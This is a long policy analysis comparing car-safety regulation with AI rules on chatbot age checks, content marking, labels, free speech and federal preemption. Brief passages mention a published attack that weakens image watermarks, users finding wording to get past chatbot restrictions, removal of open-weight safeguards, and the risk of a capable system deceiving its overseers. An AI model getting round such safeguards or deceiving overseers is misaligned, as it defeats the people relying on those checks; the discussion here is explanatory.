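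Laws that make app stores check ages are also legally unsettled. In June, the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) counted four states with such laws, none of them in effect. A judge had blocked the Texas law, an appeals court had suspended that order, and opponents had taken the matter to the Supreme Court. Utah removed the state's own power to enforce its law while an industry group was asking a court to block the law. California's age signal also comes partly from app stores, so the outcome in Texas matters for SB 1119.

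California's one success came in August, when a judge refused to block its 2024 law on addictive feeds. SB 1119 borrows that law's age standard for users without a phone signal. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not the company's speech. A chatbot's replies are harder to describe that way, because the system composes them.

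New York's chatbot law, S9051B, accepts age-check methods approved under the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive feeds. NetChoice sued to block that act in November (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). A NetChoice victory would not by itself remove the age check from S9051B, because when the SAFE for Kids rules are not in effect, the law requires operators to use any reasonable method that guards against evasion. A user's word that they are an adult does not count.

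## Marks on AI-generated content

The chatbot laws protect the person using the product. Other laws require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. These are meant to help people who come across something made by AI, such as a faked photograph or a cloned voice, and may not realise it. Like an air bag, a mark requires no action from the people it protects. But a picture may pass through an editing program and several social networks before someone sees it, and any of them can remove the mark, often by accident.

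### Three kinds of mark

A visible label is a logo in the corner of a picture, a line under a post or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. Anyone can check it by looking or listening. Cropping the picture removes the logo, and copying the picture out of the app leaves the line behind.

Signed metadata is a record stored in the file with the picture or sound. The AI company's software notes in the record that an AI system made the content. The software then computes a short code from the record and the content together, and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone can use the company's public key to confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The main standard, C2PA, is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies.

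A valid signature is strong evidence, because forging one without the key is practically impossible. But a screenshot creates a new file that contains only the picture, and many platforms write a new file when they compress an upload. In both cases the signed record is lost, and the new file looks like one that never had it.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, too faint for people to notice. In an image, it is a set of tiny changes spread over many pixels. In text, it is a bias in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several good candidates. Under a scheme that University of Maryland researchers published in 2023, a secret key sorts the possible tokens into two groups at each step, and the model favours one of them. If the groups are equal in size, a human writer, who doesn't know the key, will use the favoured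 group about half the time.

Suppose the model uses the favoured group 65 percent of the time. A 200-token passage from the model would then average 130 favoured tokens, while a human-written one would average 100. Fewer than one human-written passage in 50,000 would reach 130. In a 40-token passage, the averages are 26 and 20, and about one human-written passage in 25 would reach 26. Detectors therefore provide little evidence about short messages.

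An image watermark can survive a screenshot because the pattern is in the picture itself. Heavy compression, cropping or resizing may weaken it, as paraphrasing or translation weakens a text watermark. Only software designed to detect the pattern can find it, so anyone checking a picture needs a tool from the right company. According to IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, fact-checkers have had to upload an image to each AI company's checker in turn.

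### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2026; December 2 for marking by systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 for AI companies; 2027 for platforms; 2028 for cameras | September 1, 2025 |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
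| Result or device | A result; a voluntary code names the devices | A result for the hidden mark | Devices, in a fixed format |
| Who must act | Makers of AI systems; organisations that publish deepfakes | AI companies with over a million monthly users; large platforms; sites that host models | AI services, platforms, app stores and users |
| Removal | Article 50 has no ban; companies that sign the code must forbid it in their terms | Platforms may not knowingly strip standard data | Nobody may do it maliciously |

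**The European Union.** Article 50 requires the makers of AI systems to mark their output so that machines can detect it. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly. They must also label text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

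The marking duty began on August 2, 2026, but the European Union amended the AI Act in July to give systems already on the market until December 2. William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* reports that the Commission had proposed a six-month delay, Parliament wanted three months, and they settled on four.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, requires companies that sign it to put both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Companies may use another technique if they can prove that it works at least as well. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC says that only C2PA fits the description.

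Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can point to the Code as its way of complying. According to the European Commission, a company that doesn't sign must show national authorities that its own measures are adequate. By November 18, 103 organisations had signed the part for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories does not include Midjourney, which makes an image generator, or xAI, which makes Grok.

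The combination is more flexible than Standard 208 was, since a company can use a prescribed method or show that its own works. But it has the same weakness that led to the 1972 test dummy's rejection, the lack of an agreed measuring instrument. Under the Code, marks should withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, and error rates should be low, but no figure is given. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks by their own methods, subject to review by the authorities. AI companies have less reason to sue over this than the carmakers had, since they choose the test.

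The Code is weakest on what happens after a file leaves the AI company. Signatories must prohibit users from removing metadata and may not offer tools for removing marks, but they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee compliance downstream. The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata on those platforms. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes how three competent suppliers could each assume that one of the others was handling the label.

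The California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. AI companies must also provide a free tool for detecting their own marks. They have to offer a visible label too, but the user decides whether to apply it, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Like a manual seat belt, the visible label works only if people choose to use it, and somebody who wants to deceive others will leave it off.

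California's more important step comes on January 1, 2027, when social networks, search engines and other platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to look for data on where content came from, known as provenance data, and show it to users. Where technically feasible, they also may not knowingly strip it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. These duties cover only data that follows a widely adopted standard. The European code notes that such standards exist for signed metadata but not yet for watermarks. A platform could therefore comply without reading watermarks, the marks most likely to survive.

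The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a visible label on content from services that could mislead people, and metadata in every file. It encourages watermarks but does not require them. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that a national standard sets the format. Labels can use the letters "AI" or, in audio, a rhythm.

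Platforms in China must check each file's metadata and label the post. If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform labels it as synthetic. If only the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If neither applies but the platform finds traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected synthetic. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and app stores must check an app's labelling arrangements before listing it. No one may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a mark, or supply tools for doing so.

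One large exception lets a user ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months. Filmmakers and designers can get a clean copy, and investigators can use the record to trace a copy that somebody misuses.

### How many marks reach the viewer

The best measurements come from 2025, before the European and Californian duties began. Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38 percent. The companies that owned the largest models did better than the many small apps built on them.

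Platforms lost or ignored many of the marks that did exist. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms. The file carried C2PA metadata. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. In a larger test that autumn, the publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms, which correctly labelled about 30 percent of them.

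These tests measure different things, so multiplying their percentages would be wrong. Both platform tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise. The results therefore reflect how the companies ordinarily handle AI content, which several of them had promised to label.

Watermarks can also be removed deliberately. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published an attack on image watermarks that works without access to the detector. It cut the detection rate for the most resistant watermark to 43 percent. Many people who spread faked pictures will not try to remove watermarks, but organised fraudsters might.

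Some of the gaps are closing. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, July 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on its watermark, SynthID. If several large companies use one watermark, a single detector can check pictures from all of them. The European code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together in some way by February 2, 2027. In China, Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Douyin and other big services added labels or detection tools when the rules took effect. This shows that the companies responded to the law, but not how many labels survive when people repost the content.

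### Whether labels change what people believe

A mark may make little difference even when people see it. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message arguing for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it. The message moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

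That result is less alarming than it looks, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But a video is evidence of an event only if someone filmed the event. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants deepfake videos of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Warning participants that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it. Some who believed the warning still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt.

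Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Labels would therefore make some readers trust an accurate news report less if it was translated with AI, but would not affect their trust in lies written by hand.

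Labels may weaken further as people get used to them. In guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) warns that people can stop noticing notices they see often, which it calls "banner blindness". The warning concerns chatbots, but it applies at least as well to a feed where half the posts are labeled.

### Why a removable mark may be worth requiring

The nearest precedent in cars is the detachable automatic belt. An inspector could confirm at the factory that a car had one, but not that its owner would leave it fastened. A regulator can likewise check that an AI system marks its pictures, but not that the marks remain in the copies people see. Drivers unhooked belts because they disliked them, whereas platforms often strip metadata as a side effect of compressing files, and few users would notice if platforms kept it. Changing the software of a few large platforms should be much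 easier than changing the habits of millions of drivers.

The share of marks that survive also affects what people can conclude from a picture without one. Suppose one in five pictures on a platform is AI-generated, and 30 percent of those still carry a readable mark. Of every 100 pictures, 94 have no mark, and 14 of those are AI-generated. An unmarked picture then has a 15 percent chance of being AI-generated, only slightly below the 20 percent chance before anyone checked for a mark. If 90 percent of the marks survived, the chance would fall to about 2 percent. When few marks survive, viewers who treat unmarked pictures as genuine would be worse off than viewers who had never heard of marks.

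Open-weight models limit how high that share can go, because anyone can download and run them and can often switch off the marking. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, asked the drafters of the European code for stronger requirements on such models. For free and open-source systems, the final version asks signatories only to advise users against removing metadata. From 2027, California will bar websites from knowingly offering downloads of models that don't add the required marks, but this won't affect copies people already have.

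The case for requiring marks is fairly strong. A valid mark is good evidence that an AI system made the content, and few people who post AI pictures have a reason to remove it. A mark also does little harm when it fails, as long as nobody treats its absence as proof that the content wasn't made by AI. It never stops anyone from using a product or requires users to show their age or identity. Much of the benefit goes to platforms, researchers and fact-checkers, who can sort millions of files by machine without depending on viewers to read labels.

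When marking is voluntary, platforms have little reason to build readers for marks that few AI companies add, and AI companies have little reason to add marks that no platform reads. A legal requirement solves this problem by putting a duty on both. California's law does this, with the two duties taking effect a few months apart. China's law also covers both and bans malicious removal of the marks, so prosecutors can bring charges even when the faked content itself breaks no other law.

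California will extend the approach to cameras. As far as is technically feasible, models first produced for sale in the state from January 2028 must by default mark their photographs and recordings with the maker's name, the model and the time. A photographer whose file keeps that record could then show that the picture came from a camera, which is far easier than proving that no AI system made it.

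## Where cars and AI products differ

Because cars and AI products differ, some lessons of the Standard 208 dispute apply more strongly to AI, others less strongly, and a few do not apply.

### Measuring safety and harm

NHTSA had a usable test dummy from 1973 and records of every fatal crash in the country from 1975. Those records eventually settled questions that carmakers and regulators had argued over largely from estimates, such as how well an air bag protects a driver who isn't wearing a belt.

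AI regulators have no safety measures as good as those for cars. Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that scores on many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) closely track a model's general capability. A company can therefore appear to have made its model safer when it has only made it more capable. Data on harm are also limited. No agency keeps a full count of deaths in which a chatbot played a part, and the known cases come mostly from lawsuits that have not reached a verdict. OpenAI's weekly figure for users who show signs of suicidal intent doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed.

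In 1972 the Sixth Circuit objected that NHTSA had set limits without a reliable instrument for measuring them, and that objection applies more strongly to AI. Chatbots are also harder to test because they choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The court wanted identical results under identical conditions, which a single test conversation can't give.

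A regulator could set a maximum failure rate instead. If a chatbot offers a crisis line in every one of 3,000 test conversations, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 conversations of that kind. No carmaker could afford to crash 3,000 cars for one test, but running 3,000 conversations costs very little.

Safeguards are also easier to test in AI products than in cars. In 1977 Brock Adams had to defend his passive restraint rule with about 12,000 air bag cars on the road. A trial of a new safeguard on 1 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would have covered 8 million people. By OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent, about 12,000 of them would have shown signs of suicidal intent in a week, so a lack of field data is a weaker excuse for an AI company than it was for General Motors. But the company would run the trial and own the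 results, and its logs would not record what happened to people after they closed the app.

### Changes after sale

A carmaker can do little about a car it has already sold. The powerful air bags of the mid-1990s kept killing children for years after NHTSA allowed weaker ones, because the older cars stayed on the road. A recall depends on owners bringing their cars in, and Mashaw and Harfst noted in 2017 that NHTSA had recently been recalling more vehicles than Americans were buying new.

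An AI company can change its product in a day, for everyone or only for the people in one state. In 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed its chatbot Grok in Minnesota after the law took effect, while still asking a judge to block the law. A federal appeals court later put the ban on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*), and xAI could reverse the change as quickly as it made it.

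AI companies can update products that people already use. This weakens one lesson from cars, that a regulator must get a mandate right before it takes effect because mistakes last as long as the cars do. If a crisis protocol turns out to upset people, an update can fix it. But the ability to update also makes General Motors' decision to stop offering air cushions a stronger warning. The 10,243 buyers who already had one kept it, whereas an AI company that drops a voluntary safeguard can remove it for existing users too.

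Past compliance is also harder to prove for AI products than for cars. NHTSA can buy a car years after it was built and test it. An investigator who wants to know how a chatbot treated children last March needs the March version, and the company may not have kept it. Privacy rules can make this worse. Under New York's deletion rule, for example, an operator may be able to show that a user passed an age check but not why the user passed. AI rules therefore need record-keeping duties that were mostly unnecessary for cars.

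### Removing a safeguard

Each owner who wanted to disable the 1974 interlock had to unplug the sensor in that car or pay somebody to do it. Within a year or two, owners had disabled about a third of the interlocks, and most still worked.

Users can't disconnect a safeguard in a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers the way drivers disconnected the seat belt interlock. They can look for wording that gets around a restriction, but the company can close that gap for everyone once it notices. People will therefore probably disable fewer safeguards in these products than the interlock's history suggests. Age checks are an exception because a user can get past one with a false age or location.

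How much good the interlock did depended on the share of owners willing to tamper with it. That share hardly matters for open-weight models, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and post the altered copy for everyone else to download. A law can target the people who help with the removal, as Congress did with repair shops in 1974 and as California will do from 2027 with websites that host models, but only where it can be enforced against them. A mandate on the original developer can still protect the many people who use a finished app unmodified, but it does little against someone who sets out to do harm.

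### The number and location of makers

In 1971 the White House could settle the terms of a safety rule with the heads of four American carmakers. Foreign makers had to meet Standard 208 too, and the government could stop noncompliant cars at the port.

The most powerful AI models, like Detroit's cars, come from a few large companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Scott Franklin, calling them "the handful of companies" at the front of the field. Because there are so few, the lesson that one large, cooperative company can make a rule workable, as General Motors did for a time, applies well to AI.

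The comparison with cars holds up less well for companion chatbots and image generators, many of which are small apps built on another company's model. Drivers who hated the interlock had few other new cars to choose from, but a teenager who dislikes a time limit can find another app in minutes, perhaps one made abroad by a developer unaware of California law. An annoying safeguard in a chatbot may therefore lead people not only to disable it, as drivers did with the interlock, but also to switch to a less careful product. This makes the interlock's main lesson, that users must find a safeguard tolerable, stronger for AI.

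Arbel proposes to influence foreign developers through their customers, with a tax credit for people and businesses that subscribe to certified AI services. Credits for energy-efficient goods led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign products for the American market. The idea suits businesses that pay for AI, but it would do little for a child using a free app, because there is no subscription payment to credit.

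### The speech defence

An air bag expresses nothing, so no carmaker could argue that Standard 208 restricted its speech by requiring one. The standard did require warning lights, buzzers and later labels, but the Supreme Court did not extend the First Amendment to ordinary advertising until 1976, and stopping the warnings was never the carmakers' main goal. AI companies sell words and pictures, and the new laws require them to add certain messages or leave others out. In American courts, this is the most important difference between cars and AI products.

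Courts can apply one of three tests to a law that makes a company say something. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny, the usual starting point | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | A judge blocked Colorado's health notices on social media in 2025 |
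| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | A judge left California's rule on AI training data in force in 2026 |
| *Zauderer*, for factual commercial disclosures | The message is factual and uncontroversial, relates reasonably to the interest and is not too burdensome | An appeals court upheld a city's notice about mobile phone radiation in 2019 |

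A Colorado law required platforms to tell minors about the alleged health effects of using them. Judge William Martínez treated the required message as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, according to Calvert's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* (2026). He found that the law would probably fail because it was not narrowly tailored to help minors.

California's training-data law did better. It requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued, and on March 4, 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the summaries are commercial speech because they help the public decide which model to use. But Bernal declined to use the most lenient First Amendment test, because the Supreme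 Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. Under the intermediate test, he thought it was too early to say whether California had required more than it needed, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief defends the public's need to know how these systems work.

Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be drawing an unofficial line between telling people how a product works and telling them it is harmful. The Ninth Circuit has struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Requiring only plain facts is legally safer, but it excludes much of what legislators would most like a chatbot to tell its users, since the evidence on emotional harm from chatbots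 is at least as disputed as the evidence on glyphosate.

This defence can now apply to warnings on physical goods. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that required warnings on food and drink containing any of 44 ingredients. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Law Requiring Food Warning Labels Likely Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that he objected because the law dictated the state's message word for word. A carmaker today might be able to contest the required text of an air bag label on a sun visor, but still not the requirement to install the air bag.

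Rules on what a chatbot can say might conflict with the First Amendment, and no appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. After a Florida teenager killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI's maker, which argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's replies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando said she was "not prepared to hold" that the replies were speech, and let claims of defective design go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. FIRE, a free speech group, argues that the ruling broke with how courts have long applied the First Amendment.

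A state can regulate the safety of a chatbot's replies much as NHTSA regulated air bags if the replies are a product, but if they are speech, New York's list of forbidden features will probably have to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass.

Courts have not settled the matter for images either. On September 4, 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's nudification ban, which had passed 197 to 1. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his view that a company truly afraid of irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. The ruling was about timing and left the free speech claim open. Laws on election deepfakes have had mixed results in court. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a court had blocked California's on First Amendment grounds, while Minnesota's had survived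 so far.

The lesson from cars that a warning is the safeguard least likely to end in court does not hold for AI.

### One federal standard or many state laws

Carmakers had one rule to fight, because the 1966 Act displaced differing state standards. A single act of Congress ended the interlock requirement nationwide, and Raymond Peck's decision alone rescinded the passive restraint rule.

Opponents of the chatbot laws would have to win state by state, which makes the laws harder to eliminate. But state laws lack some of the protections that federal agency rules have. *State Farm* required NHTSA to explain why it was abandoning a rule, while a state legislature can repeal a law without giving a reason. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI Act of 2024 with a law focused on notices, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled.

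The Trump administration and the technology industry want federal law to override many state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describe the main attempts.

| Date | Attempt | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
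| December 2025 | An executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | In effect, with no court ruling on its theory |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for one "minimally burdensome" standard | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | A House draft that would displace state laws for three years | Its sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July |
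| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that conflicting laws like Colorado's must give way | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties for AI developers in three areas | A co-sponsor's outline would now let stronger state laws stand |

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute broadly displaced state AI laws. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but had not reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

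The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can displace state law on their own. The history of Standard 208 supports this view. The rule in *Geier* could block a state lawsuit because it came from an agency that Congress had told to set standards. An executive order and a policy statement have much less legal authority.

The industry's argument is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that displacing state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption. More than nine-tenths of the saving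 depends on one forecast by an interested party. Complying with many different laws is a real burden, but this estimate doesn't measure it.

Even as first written, the FRONTIER Act would leave most of the companion chatbot laws alone, because it concerns risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and it exempts protections for minors. The outline that Representative Lori Trahan released on November 19 goes further and would let state laws be stricter than the federal rules. For cars, by contrast, a state standard had to match the federal one exactly.

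Applying a floor requires someone to decide which of two laws protects people more. This is easy with crash tests, because a chest acceleration limit of 50 times gravity is stricter than a limit of 60. It is much harder with AI. New York's memory rule restricts a chatbot more than California's does, but California's, with its safety exception, might better protect a child with a peanut allergy.

### Arguments for and against learning from cars

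Some writers treat the history of car safety as a guide to regulating technology. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a blog post, describes the same sequence in cars and medicines, in which an industry denies the harm, then says nobody knows enough to regulate, then says customers will demand safety if they want it. Once regulated, the industry finds that compliance costs less than it feared. The post concludes that anyone who trusts the market with AI should have to explain why this time is different.

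Some of the air bag story gives reason to doubt the industry's objections. Carmakers' cost estimates rose as the parts got cheaper, and by 1990 Chrysler was advertising the air bags it had sued to stop. But the carmakers were right about the danger to children and the value of a fastened belt. Buyers did choose air bags once a federal deadline had pushed companies to make them standard. The record is a good reason to check an industry's objections one at a time rather than assume that they are false.

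Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. Two bills to speed up the introduction of driverless cars failed in Congress after 2017, partly because safety groups opposed them, and more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but they argue that delay also harms people and that "real-world results, not speculative fears" should decide how governments regulate AI. They want Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models.

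Far fewer than 278,000 deaths can fairly be attributed to the failed bills, because any new kind of car takes many years to replace the old ones. But the principle of counting the deaths caused by delay is sound, and it applies to delayed safeguards as much as to delayed products. Supporters of air bags relied on it when they counted the deaths that each postponement would cause.

Waiting for results did not work for air bags. When General Motors was free to choose, it sold too few to produce useful data, and Coleman's demonstration fell through before it began. Waiting is more likely to work for AI because hundreds of millions of people already use the products. Results could arrive quickly if companies had to measure and publish them, but that requirement would itself be a mandate. Driverless cars are also easier to evaluate than chatbots because anyone can compare crashes per mile.

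Arbel accepts the comparison with cars but thinks AI is not yet ready for safety mandates. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required belts in new American cars. "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," Arbel writes. Arbel therefore argues that governments should first pay for safety research, buy from careful companies and give prizes, then write mandates later. Arbel concedes that companies might pass off ordinary capability research as safety work to collect the money.

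This argument is persuasive for the hardest problems, such as making sure that a very capable system does not deceive the people overseeing it. Nobody knows what device to require for that or how to test it, and even the judges who let NHTSA require unfinished technology insisted on a working test. The argument is less persuasive for the laws now in force. Crisis referrals, notices that the user is talking to a machine and signed records in image files already exist, but it is unclear how much good they do. Seat belts also show that having a proven device is not enough, since they went unused in most American cars for two decades.

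NHTSA ended up following a sequence close to Arbel's. Mashaw and Harfst found that since about 2000 it had mostly required equipment that carmakers were already fitting in large numbers, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Few companies sued, since the rules required little they weren't already doing. Many of these devices might have spread without any rule, and Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable on air bags may have led to more deaths.
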